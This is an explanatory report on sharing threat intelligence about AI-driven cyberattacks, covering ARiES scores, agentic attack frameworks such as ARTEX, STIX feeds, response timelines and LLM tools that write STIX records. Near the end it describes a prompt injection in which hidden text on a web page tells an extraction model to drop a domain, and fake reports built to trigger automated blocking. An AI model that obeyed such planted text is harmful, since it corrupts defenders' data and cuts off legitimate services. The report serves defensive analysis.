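Recipients of an ARiES score therefore have to trust Anthropic's calculation. A producer can make the score more useful by sharing its three components in a STIX extension along with the total. In the invented example, the novice with the worm got 52 points, but a criminal with clear intent and poor results could get the same total. Anthropic might warn the novice and add a safeguard, whereas the criminal would need an investigation.

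A producer shouldn't put the score in the "confidence" field, even though that field also runs from 0 to 100. Recipients would read a 52 as moderate doubt about whether the record is correct.

### What a high score says about success

Guru and colleagues say that their scores measure how concerning a case is and are "not predictions" of whether an attack will succeed. GTG-1002 received the maximum score although it broke into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets.

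A score of concern can't be tested the way a prediction can. If an analyst gives each of 100 attacks a 60% chance of success and only 20 succeed, the analyst's method is bad. For scores of concern, Anthropic could instead check whether high-scoring accounts went on to do more damage than low-scoring ones, but it bans the accounts, which cuts short many of the attacks that would provide the evidence.

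*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a method that explicitly accounts for whether attacks succeed. The researchers choose representative attack scenarios and, for each one, estimate the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm it does. They use ATT&CK to model the steps of the attack. As a baseline, they first estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI, based on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.

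Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that 50 attackers each launch four attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $2 million of harm. The expected harm is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. If AI lets each attacker launch 40 attacks a year, of which 2% succeed, the expected harm rises to $80 million a year, even though each attack is less likely to succeed.

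Multiplication is the right choice here because a scenario with no attackers does no harm. The researchers' own model is a more detailed Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of different events. But an investigator can't use an estimate for a scenario to decide which of fifty accounts to look at first, which is what ARiES is for.

### Uplift and levels of capability

Anthropic uses a different measure, uplift, in its September 2026 report. Uplift is how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and Anthropic judges it by speed, scale and depth. The report describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Groups like this have long written custom malware, so much of the uplift here was probably speed.

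Uplift and ARiES can rank the same attackers differently. A state group with its own developers might get a high ARiES score because of its intent and impact, even if AI only made its work faster. A novice might depend entirely on AI and still do little damage. Uplift better fits ARiES's full name, "AI Risk Enablement Score", but it's harder to estimate because nobody can observe what the attacker would have done without AI.

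The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several AI companies founded, describes threat models that include assumptions about attackers' capabilities, from novices to advanced groups. A company can use these levels to plan which attackers its defences should stop, but they are categories and don't produce a score. As with STIX's sophistication scale, a novice with a capable agent doesn't fit neatly at either end.

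## Who shares what, and whether it arrives in time

Only a model provider can calculate an ARiES score, because only the provider has the attacker's prompts. Other facts about an attack are also scattered, so a complete record may need contributions from several companies that have never dealt with each other. The record protects the next target only if it arrives before the attack.

### Who sees which part of an attack

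The victim sees traffic, logins, commands and files. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) lists the evidence organisations should keep after the FBI's warning about ARTEX, such as sign-in and audit records from Microsoft's cloud services and data from their own log-monitoring systems. These can show that one account made dozens of requests in a few seconds, but not what the operator asked the agents to do.

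The model provider sees the account, the prompts, the model's replies and any results the agent sends back to the model. These results often identify the target, which is probably how Anthropic knew whom to notify about GTG-1002. But the provider can't see what an attacker does without the model, such as logging in by hand with a password an agent found.

With PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that Ukraine calls LAMEHUG, the victims and the AI host had access to different evidence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, the MITRE engineer Gianpaolo Russo says that a scan of the program would have found no malicious payload, only descriptions of tasks in ordinary language. The malware sent these to an Alibaba model hosted by Hugging Face, and the model returned the commands to run. A victim that captured the program could read the tasks, and one with good logging could also recover the commands. Hugging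 Face could see requests from every infected machine, perhaps including some whose owners had noticed nothing.

Researchers sometimes see both sides by finding an attacker's server. Shivam reports in *ARTEX explained* that the security company Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX dashboards and got into the databases of 10 that their operators had misconfigured. That is about 0.4%, so defenders can't rely on such mistakes.

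| Observer | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Traffic, logins, commands, files | Prompts, other victims |
| Model provider | Accounts, prompts, replies, results sent to the model | Steps taken without the model |
| Researcher on an attacker's server | Settings, instructions, stolen data | What happened before or after the server was exposed |

Google comes closest to seeing both attackers' use of AI and their break-ins, because it runs the Gemini models and investigates break-ins through Mandiant. According to Help Net Security, Google's quarterly report on attackers' use of AI draws on both. But Google can match the two only when an attacker uses Gemini against a Mandiant client. One espionage group linked to China used a program called CC Switch to send its questions to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, so three providers could each have held part of the evidence.

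Two companies can link their evidence if both have recorded the same detail. For example, a victim could send an AI provider the exact times of an attack and the domain name of the attacked machine, and the provider could search for accounts whose agents were working on that domain at those times. This only works if the victim can guess which provider to ask.

### What the model providers publish

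Anthropic mostly publishes narrative reports. Security researchers criticised its November 2025 report on GTG-1002 because it contained no indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, thought existing detections would probably catch the open-source tools the group had used. He took the lack of indicators as a sign that Anthropic did not want others to check its claims.

Indicators might have helped other companies less than the critics assumed. The group's tools were common, and an address from September 2025 could have been out of date by the time Anthropic published in November. Anthropic had also notified affected organisations privately. The objection about checking is stronger, because a few addresses or hashes would have let other security companies look for the campaign in their own data instead of relying on Anthropic's account.

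Guru and colleagues have since written that Anthropic shares technical indicators, techniques and investigative findings with partners in government and industry "on an ongoing basis". They don't say who these partners are, which format Anthropic uses or how quickly it shares the information. A hospital that isn't a partner, and doesn't receive data from one, gets only the published narrative.

OpenAI also publishes narrative case studies of accounts it has banned. In a 2024 report, it sorted the requests of suspected state groups into categories such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance". Readers could use these categories to compare groups, but not to set firewall rules.

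Google's reports are narratives too, though Google has added detection rules for ARTEX that customers can run. Its third-quarter report for 2026 also includes a case that only a provider could have reported. A Chinese espionage group was using Gemini to design a penetration-testing framework that would observe a target, reason about it and act. Google disabled the group's assets while the group was still trying to build the framework, so there was no victim yet to report it. A STIX record of the case could contain an intrusion set and a description of what the group wanted, but no indicators that others could look for on their own networks.

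Microsoft's public posts on ARTEX describe groups and behaviour, sometimes with numbers that defenders could turn into rules. For example, Diário de Notícias' *Serviços de informações alertam para ciberataques automatizados por IA* cites Microsoft's figure of up to 2,900 requests a minute in one campaign. According to Lekssays, Sencar and Yu's *From Text to Actionable Intelligence* (2025), Microsoft is one of several companies that provide STIX data with their threat reports, but vendors often reserve such data for subscribers, and the public data is mostly indicators.

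### What the official advisories contained

National agencies published a series of warnings about agentic offensive frameworks in November 2026. The table summarizes public accounts of four of them.

| Agency | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions | 5 November | Weaknesses in ARTEX's limits on what its agents may attack, and advice to fix minor misconfigurations |
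| FBI | 13 November | Techniques, indicators and protective measures |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | 24 November | An eight-point plan for defenders |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 30 November | Advice on network exposure, detection and incident response |

Only the FBI's notice appears to have included indicators. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* and Arete both mention the indicators but not a machine-readable file. The FBI usually distributes these notices, which it calls FLASH reports, as PDFs, so recipients may have had to extract the indicators themselves. iAfrica also reports that a researcher known as MalwareMustDie released free detection rules for ARTEX.

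US agencies publish STIX files with some advisories. In May 2025, CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning about LummaC2, a program that steals passwords and other data, and offered its indicators as STIX files in XML and JSON, which a company could load directly. However, the indicators came from infections between November 2023 and May 2025, so the oldest were about 18 months old when the warning was published.

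The other November notices gave advice that doesn't depend on recognising a particular attacker. CERT-EU told organisations not to ignore minor misconfigurations, because agents can chain several small weaknesses into a serious one. The UK centre's plan, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, includes making error messages uninformative, so an agent can't use them to plan its next step, and planting fake credentials where no legitimate user would go. An agent that tries everything will probably touch them, which warns the defender and uses up the agent's time.

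CISA explained why it didn't treat these frameworks as a new kind of attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency as saying that they "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers, but increase speed, scale and the variety of attack paths. That is a good reason to tell companies to patch their systems and limit access, but machine-readable files could still be useful. CISA recommends watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outbound traffic, and a producer could write each of these as a detection rule and share it in STIX. Recipients could then run the rules on the day the warning came out, though they would have to adjust the thresholds to their own networks.

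Advisories can also mention AI without being about it. According to Anomali, a threat intelligence company, five agencies confirmed in a joint warning in 2026 that attackers had used AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, which run equipment in places such as water utilities.

Warnings about ARTEX came weeks after attackers began using it. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had begun using the framework by August 2026, at least ten weeks before the FBI's notice. Amazon was faster. Its decoy systems, which it uses to attract and study attackers, recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, according to The Vanguard USA. Amazon published its findings on 13 November, 41 days after the first record and eight days after the last.

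These figures measure public announcements, and an agency may warn likely victims privately much sooner. The UK centre's Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The FBI's 2026 cyber strategy includes using AI to decide which victims to notify first, CyberScoop reports.

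### What US law lets companies share

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share threat information with each other or with the government. The Act and the agency are both abbreviated CISA. A speaker on the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast explains that the Act covers "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures", including information about attackers' techniques, as long as the company shares it for a cybersecurity purpose.

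Nothing in that description depends on whether the attacker used AI, so a victim could share traces of an ARTEX intrusion on the same terms as traces of any other intrusion. A model provider has a harder decision. A prompt asking for malware probably qualifies, because it describes a method of attack. But the Act requires companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, and an account's history can mix such information with evidence of the attack. The attacker in the Korean bank case, for example, asked the same AI tool for help with a CV. A provider would have to decide whether details from that request identify the attacker or just describe a person who once used the account.

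The legal protection has also been unreliable. Congress let the Act expire at the end of September 2025, then revived it in November for less than three months. Companies that rely on it have to check that it is in force when they share information.

### How to measure a feed

A feed is a regular supply of threat data, such as a TAXII collection that a company checks every hour. Researchers judge feeds by four main measures:

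- volume, the number of new indicators in a given period
- coverage, the share of all relevant threats that the feed contains
- accuracy, the share of the feed's entries that really are malicious
- latency, the delay between the first sign of a threat and its appearance in the feed

Suppose a feed lists 400 addresses as ARTEX consoles, and 320 of them are. Its accuracy is 320 / 400, or 80%. If there are 1,600 consoles, its coverage is 320 / 1,600, or 20%. But the total is uncertain because some consoles sit behind firewalls. If there are 3,200, the same feed's coverage is 10%.

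In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues applied measures like these to 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes. Most addresses appeared in only one feed. Most feeds contained fewer than 2% of the addresses that a large network sensor had caught scanning the internet. Even for the most active scanners, coverage was only about 10%. Larger feeds weren't reliably better.

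*Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence: Does It Really Help?* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines about six million STIX objects that ten public sources shared between 2014 and 2023. According to Lekssays and colleagues' summary, indicators made up more than 90% of the data, and a quarter of STIX's domain object types never appeared. Producers usually shared malicious URLs within two to four days of an incident, but other kinds of object took 43 to 109 days in the cases examined. Jin and colleagues also found that 19% of the threat actor data was wrong and that only 0.09% of indicators came with a rule for detecting an attack.

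The data contained no relationship objects connecting domain objects. In the GreyKettle example, the second company would have received the pattern for the domain, but not the link that marks it as an indicator of GreyKettle. This also limits what a STIX extension for AI can achieve. The one sketched earlier adds its fields to a relationship, so producers can't share those fields unless they publish relationships.

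Both studies used data from before agentic offensive frameworks. These frameworks could make feeds look better than they are. Suppose an agent writes a new web shell for every victim, and each victim shares its hash within an hour. The feed would have high volume, nearly perfect accuracy and low latency, but none of its hashes would match anything at another company. For such attacks, a feed also needs a measure of reuse, such as the share of its indicators that at least one other organisation has seen.

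### A six-hour campaign against the clock

In the cloud intrusion described earlier, agents working from one victim's account stole other organisations' credentials in less than six hours. Help Net Security reports that this included the time the attacker spent planning and building the campaign with an AI coding chatbot. Mandiant investigated the case in the second quarter of 2026, but Google didn't describe it publicly until September.

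The timeline below uses hypothetical delays to examine whether a shared record could have protected anyone. It starts when the agents reach their first outside victim. In the first case, people do most of the work. In the second, software does most of it, a person makes one quick check, and lawyers have already approved what the company may share.

| Step | People do the work | Time elapsed | Software does most of it | Time elapsed |
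|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first victim's systems raise an alert | 30 min | 0:30 | 5 min | 0:05 |
| Someone, or a program, looks at it | 1 h | 1:30 | 10 min | 0:15 |
| Separate the attacker's traces from normal activity | 2 h | 3:30 | 30 min | 0:45 |
| Remove sensitive details and get approval | 3 h | 6:30 | 15 min | 1:00 |
| Convert to STIX and upload | 30 min | 7:00 | 1 min | 1:01 |
| The recipient's software next checks the server | 1 h | 8:00 | 5 min | 1:06 |
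| The recipient decides to act | 1 h | 9:00 | 5 min | 1:11 |

In the first case, the record takes effect after nine hours, at least three hours after the campaign ended. Its delays aren't unusually long. Help Net Security reports Florian Roth of Nextron Systems as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists approval chains that require human sign-off among the hardest gaps for defenders to close.

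If the agents reach new victims at a steady rate over a campaign of length T, a record that takes effect after a delay D can help at most a share of 1 − D/T of the victims. In the second case, D is 71 minutes and T is 360 minutes, so the record could arrive in time for about 80% of them. If D is longer than T, the record can't help any of them.

The shared information would also have to include something that matches the attackers' activity. Because the agents kept changing their IP addresses, a rule that detected their behaviour would have been more useful than a list of addresses, but such a rule takes longer to write and test.

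Longer campaigns give defenders much more time. Vapor Panda's agents worked through more than 200 organisations in 11 days. With the nine-hour delay, a record from the first victim could have reached about 97% of the others in time (1 − 9/264). With the two to four days that Jin and colleagues found for URLs, it could still have reached between 64% and 82%, and with a delay of 43 days, none. The group used a single ARTEX controller throughout, so part of the record might well have stayed valid, provided the other victims could see a trace of that controller. Sharing is still worthwhile, then, against agents that attack many organisations over days, even when each intrusion takes only minutes.

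After the six-hour campaign ended, the most valuable information was probably the list of stolen credentials, because their owners could have changed them before the attacker used or sold them. The security company Elastic found, according to MeriTalk, that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. But someone who steals thousands in an afternoon may not use them all at once. As with stolen API keys, the owners need a direct warning rather than a record in a feed.

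### Language models that write STIX records

Software could shorten several steps in the timeline. Most research so far has focused on one of them, turning a written report into STIX. AZERG, a tool built by Lekssays and colleagues, divides this work into four subtasks, and a person can correct the output of each one before the next begins.

| Subtask | Example for GreyKettle | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
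| Find the things that STIX can describe | "GreyKettle", "cdn-update.example" | 84.4% |
| Decide the type of each | Malware, domain name | 88.5% |
| Find which pairs are related | GreyKettle and the domain | 95.5% |
| Choose the type of relationship | "communicates-with" | 84.6% |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of the tool's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers it finds. On the first subtask, AZERG's precision was 90.9%, so about one in eleven of the items it reported was wrong. Its recall was 78.8%, meaning it missed about one item in five. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, found fewer than half of the items.

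Lekssays and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on reports in which experts had marked the objects and relationships. The full set contained 141 reports, with 4,011 objects and 2,075 relationships. They tested the model on 11 full reports from eight companies whose reports were not in the training data. The slowest subtask took 2.57 seconds per query.

If the subtasks run one after another without corrections, the tool gets only roughly 40% of relationships right. It has to find both objects, give each the right type, notice that they are related and choose the right relationship. It finds and types one object correctly about 0.79 × 0.88, or 70%, of the time, and both about 49% of the time. Multiplying by the scores for the last two steps lowers that to roughly 40%. The estimate is crude because it assumes that errors are independent and treats F1 scores as success rates,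 but it explains why the design includes a person at every stage.

Some errors come from the language of threat reports. In one test passage about a piece of malware called DodgeBox, the only correct answer was the malware's name. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all added other items, such as the encryption method. AZERG wrongly listed the encryption method and a variable called "Config". Human experts also disagreed, for example over whether malware that checks for a program on a machine "uses" that program.

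AZERG also leaves out much of what an analyst would want to know about an AI-enabled attacker. It extracts names and relationships but doesn't fill in the objects' other fields, and it can't read diagrams. Because it starts from a finished report, it could have saved only the half hour spent on conversion in the nine-hour timeline.

Vasan and colleagues tested models on the steps before that. They ran 49 malware samples in a monitored environment and replayed five real intrusions on a network they built, then gave the evidence to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2. All three models separated malicious traces from normal activity better than fixed rules and recognised ATT&CK techniques that the rules missed. But they recovered only a fraction of the indicators that analysts marked, and they sometimes made claims that the evidence didn't support.

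The models were better at the later steps. All three wrote STIX files that preserved the findings they were given. When the researchers told them to put privacy first, the models found nearly every detail that identified the victim, but they had trouble telling the victim's systems from the attacker's. A model that removed the attacker's domain along with the victim's host names would produce a record that is safe to share but doesn't help the recipients.

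Few teams yet use language models to analyse logs for threat intelligence. In a survey of 18 practitioners by Vasan and colleagues, only three did, and 16 doubted that AI could filter raw logs reliably. Thirteen named data privacy as an obstacle. Running an open-weight model on a company's own machines would remove part of that obstacle, since the logs would stay in-house.

### When false reports travel as fast as true ones

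In the automated version of the timeline, a mistake would also reach recipients in 71 minutes. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a convincing report about an invented campaign and listing a payment service's address among its indicators. If an extraction tool converts the report and recipients block the address automatically, the attacker has cut them off from the service without attacking it.

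Fake reports can fool both people and software. Ranade and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a much weaker model than today's, to write threat intelligence and mixed its output with genuine text. Cybersecurity professionals who judged the samples accepted most of the fake ones as true.

A report could also target the extraction tool itself. AZERG accepts web pages and strips out all formatting except headings, so text hidden from human readers, such as white letters on a white background, could reach the model as ordinary text. A page's author could use hidden text to instruct the model to ignore a certain domain, which would be a prompt injection against the defender's own software. A reviewer who compares the output with the visible page could notice the missing domain, but only by looking for it.

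Copying makes false reports harder to correct. Suppose ten companies each run a tool on the same fake report and share the results. Each tool creates its own STIX objects with new IDs, so a recipient could mistake the ten records for independent observations. Producers can prevent this by citing the original report in the "external_references" field. A producer can also withdraw its own record by setting the "revoked" field to true, but this doesn't affect the other nine.

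Recipients could automatically block an unfamiliar domain for a day, since a mistake would do little harm and the block would expire on its own. For an address that belongs to a bank, a supplier or a large cloud provider, they could wait to block it until a person has checked it or a second organisation reports a sighting from its own logs. Waiting would let some fast attacks through, so it makes sense only where a wrong block would do more damage than the attack.
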